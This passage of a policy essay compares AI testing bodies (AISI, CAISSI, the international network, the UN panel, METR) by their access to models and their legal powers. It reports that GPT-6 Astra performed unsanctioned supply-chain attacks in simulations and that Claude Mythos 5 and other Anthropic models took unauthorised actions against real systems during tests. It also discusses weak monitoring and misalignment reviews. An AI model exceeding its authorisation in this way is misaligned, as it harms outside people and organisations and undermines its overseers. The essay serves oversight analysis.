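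Building the test was the slow part and took five months. If METR's estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months is right, models can handle tasks about 2.6 times as long at the end of such a project as at the start. Zero Energy was already out of date as a measure of the best models when AISI first tested them with it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

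The results had no automatic legal consequence. AISI said they supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability in the company's own safety rules. OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch. The official response, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), asks organisations in general, as possible victims, to reassess their defences. This is sensible advice, but it leaves the developer's obligations unchanged.

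In September, AISI also produced a finding that had no legal force. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in tests before release, the model went beyond its instructions more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI may have changed its safeguards in response to either set of tests. Such influence could be valuable, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it happened.

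If an evaluation raised serious concerns, EU law would allow the AI Office to demand changes to a model or restrict it, but would not require the office to act. In principle, the EU's scientific panel could base an alert on a British report, and that alert could lead to enforcement. But Britain's AISI has no duty to send the EU its unpublished evidence, and the companies might object if it did.

State testing also carries risks. In one of AISI's cyber tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as was its standard practice, but has since stopped doing so. AISI itself disclosed the incident in August. A laboratory that tests the most dangerous models with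 their safeguards off needs safety rules and outside supervision as much as the developers do. An international laboratory would also need to know which country's law applied if something went wrong.

### The American centre

The US counterpart to AISI is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has almost the same formal position as AISI and also relies on voluntary agreements with developers, but it has accomplished much less in 2026.

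ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a struggling institution. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, although most of the leading developers are American. A new director lasted only days in April, and the next resigned within a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why.

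The White House has meanwhile gained influence over the US AI testing centre. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites The Information's report that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. The centre could gain influence over policy and lose the freedom to publish at the same time.

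Some work continues through partnerships. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. This is a cheap way to get expertise, but Scale sells services to AI developers, and one of them, Meta, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. A government that uses such a test needs staff who can check the test itself.

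Outsiders have little to compare the centre's work with. The government finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that the country should not accept AI's most important outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

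Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September to add enforcement, Mills reports. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. CAISSI is in the same department, so one cabinet secretary would oversee both research and penalties. The department also promotes American business, and the bill's sponsors would need to deal with that conflict more urgently than with any between research and regulation.

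Neither AISI nor CAISSI has power over companies, so something else must explain their different results. The obvious candidates are funding, stable leadership and permission to publish. An international AI institution that lacked any of these could fail, whatever functions its founders gave it.

### The network of institutes and the UN panel

National institutes began to work together formally in November 2024, when nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its members include Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. It aims to build a common scientific understanding of AI risks, agree on good evaluation methods and help countries with less expertise take part.

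The network's joint tests have concentrated on method. In the first exercise, several institutes tested the same Meta model and compared their results. Later exercises covered safety in languages other than English, and then agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers. Before institutes can rely on each other's results, they need to know how much small choices, such as the number of steps an agent may take, change a score. These exercises are useful preparation for an inspectorate, just as the OPCW's proficiency tests prepare its laboratories, although institutes in the network cannot fail and lose their status as OPCW laboratories can.

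The network has no authority over its members or developers. It can't require an institute to run a test, publish a result or accept another's findings, and it has no right of access to any model. A member can choose to do less, as the American centre's silence shows. In December 2025 the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and the United States had dropped "Safety" from its own. The network's new name describes its technical work accurately, but also suggests that governments find it easier to agree on how to measure AI systems than on which of them are too dangerous. A regulator would need agreement on both.

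The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers more countries but does no testing. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. They serve as individuals and review existing research, and the Assembly asked them for a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not recommend specific policies. The panel answers to nearly every government, so its findings could be hard to dismiss as the view of a few rich countries. However, it is also the body least able to discover what companies have not disclosed.

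For example, the panel issued a brief on AI agents in September 2026, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face. Governments without their own experts can learn from a scientific assessment how such an incident is possible and how much researchers know about preventing another. But the panel can't demand OpenAI's records or rerun the models, so it depends largely on what companies publish about an incident. Governments also don't have to act on its findings.

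### What METR saw

Companies also invite private evaluators to check their claims. METR's reviews of Anthropic show what difference it can make to have the kind of access requested in the September appeal.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the company's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the internal version rather than the redacted public one. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

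Examples withheld from the public version of the report led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who had read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in one of the main safeguards, and they can't tell by how much because the examples are still secret. This case shows that a regulator should not assume redactions are harmless, though one section of one company's report doesn't show that they usually hide bad news.

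Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or to veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication. This is to the company's credit, but readers who see only published reviews can't know how many a company has blocked. The reviewers also had only the internal report to work with, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight.

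METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other data, and this time METR had the right to tell readers about redactions. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The two reviews cover different subjects, so the additional data may not explain the sharper disagreement.

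The November review covers the models of 15 July, just over 16 weeks earlier. At METR's own doubling rate, time horizons would have doubled in that time. Such a review can help judge a company's methods but comes too late to inform a decision on whether to release a model.

Outside review can also have an effect before the reviewers read anything. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. A formal request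 from a regulator might well have had the same effect, since the company found the gap while preparing its records for someone else.

### Access by consent or by law

The bodies differ in more than their legal powers.

| Body | Access to models | People and money | Speed | Who could put pressure on it | Main effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand it | 36 evaluation staff | First requests within weeks of gaining its powers | Commission and member states | Questions to developers |
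| AISI | By agreement, often before release | About $80 million a year | Results 18 days after testing | British government and developers | Public findings and advice |
| CAISSI | By agreement | $10 million a year | Hard to judge without published reports | White House | Little in public |
| International network | Only through its members | Members' own staff | Occasional joint exercises | Member governments | Better test methods |
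| UN panel | None of its own | 40 experts | Yearly report, with shorter briefs | UN member states | Shared account of the science |
| METR | By agreement, including internal records | A non-profit's staff | Months after the date it assesses | Developers | Published disagreement with a company |

AISI has the most impressive results and no power to compel anyone. Its defenders can argue that this is no coincidence. A developer is more willing to hand over an unreleased model, switch off its safeguards and let its engineers answer questions if the testers can't use the results to block a launch. Suppose that cooperation is worth *B* to the developer, because it gets free expert testing and some credibility with governments. The chance of a bad finding is *q*, such a finding would cost *L*, and refusing access would lead to a penalty *F*. The developer cooperates if

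*B* + *F* > *qL*

Suppose the benefit of cooperating, *B*, is 10 and the chance of a bad finding, *q*, is 20%. With a research institute, the penalty for refusing, *F*, is zero, and a bad finding causes only embarrassment, which we can count as a loss, *L*, of 30. The expected loss is 6, so the developer cooperates. If the testers can stop a launch, *L* might rise to 200 and the expected loss to 40. The developer then refuses unless the penalty for refusing exceeds 30. Giving a laboratory regulatory power without a penalty for refusing access could therefore reduce its access.

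The EU's law allows fines for companies that refuse to cooperate. But a company that has to cooperate can still do the minimum. It might supply the model with its safeguards on, limit how many runs the testers can do, or answer every question through lawyers. AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra would have been much less informative under those conditions. The AI Office would need enough expertise to specify exactly what it wanted, and with 36 people it may also depend on companies' goodwill.

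A more basic weakness of voluntary access is that a company can withdraw it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded outside evaluators access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has no authority over the company "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic’s discretion". Banks, by contrast, cannot dismiss their supervisors. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

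METR provides some meaningful check, although Gyges concludes that it provides none. Its reviews contradicted Anthropic on important points, and preparing for its scrutiny brought a serious incident to light. But METR can only publish its disagreements and cannot stop a model. A company is also most likely to withdraw access when it has something alarming to hide, which is when the public most needs the evaluators. The same applies to AISI, although turning away a government institute would carry a larger political risk.

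Britain could pass a law requiring access, and companies may cooperate with AISI partly to make one seem unnecessary. They may also value its specialists and its links with the NCSC, which few private evaluators could match. AISI's success therefore doesn't prove that companies cooperate because it has no legal power. Cooperation is also possible when access is compulsory, since Euratom's analysts have worked inside the La Hague plant for more than two decades under a treaty that gives its operator no choice.

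An international laboratory could ask for access by agreement, while a separate unit or its member states kept the legal power to demand it. Deciding which findings the laboratory must pass to enforcement staff is difficult. Developers would become as guarded with the laboratory as they are with a regulator if it passed on every odd result. But if it passed on nothing, officials could repeat what happened between 1966 and 1968, when American regulators released weak influenza vaccine although their own files contained evidence of a failure, and no rule required anyone to act on it. A fixed threshold would be a reasonable compromise. Ordinary findings would stay with the scientists and the developer, while a finding such as the one on GPT-6.2 Astra would go to the people who can restrict a model.

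The next few frontier models should provide better evidence of how much legal power helps a public body get access to them. Companies that sell in both Britain and the EU will deal with a British research institute that can only request access and an EU regulator that can require it. If both published the type of access they requested, how long each company took to provide it and what it refused, other governments could see the difference.
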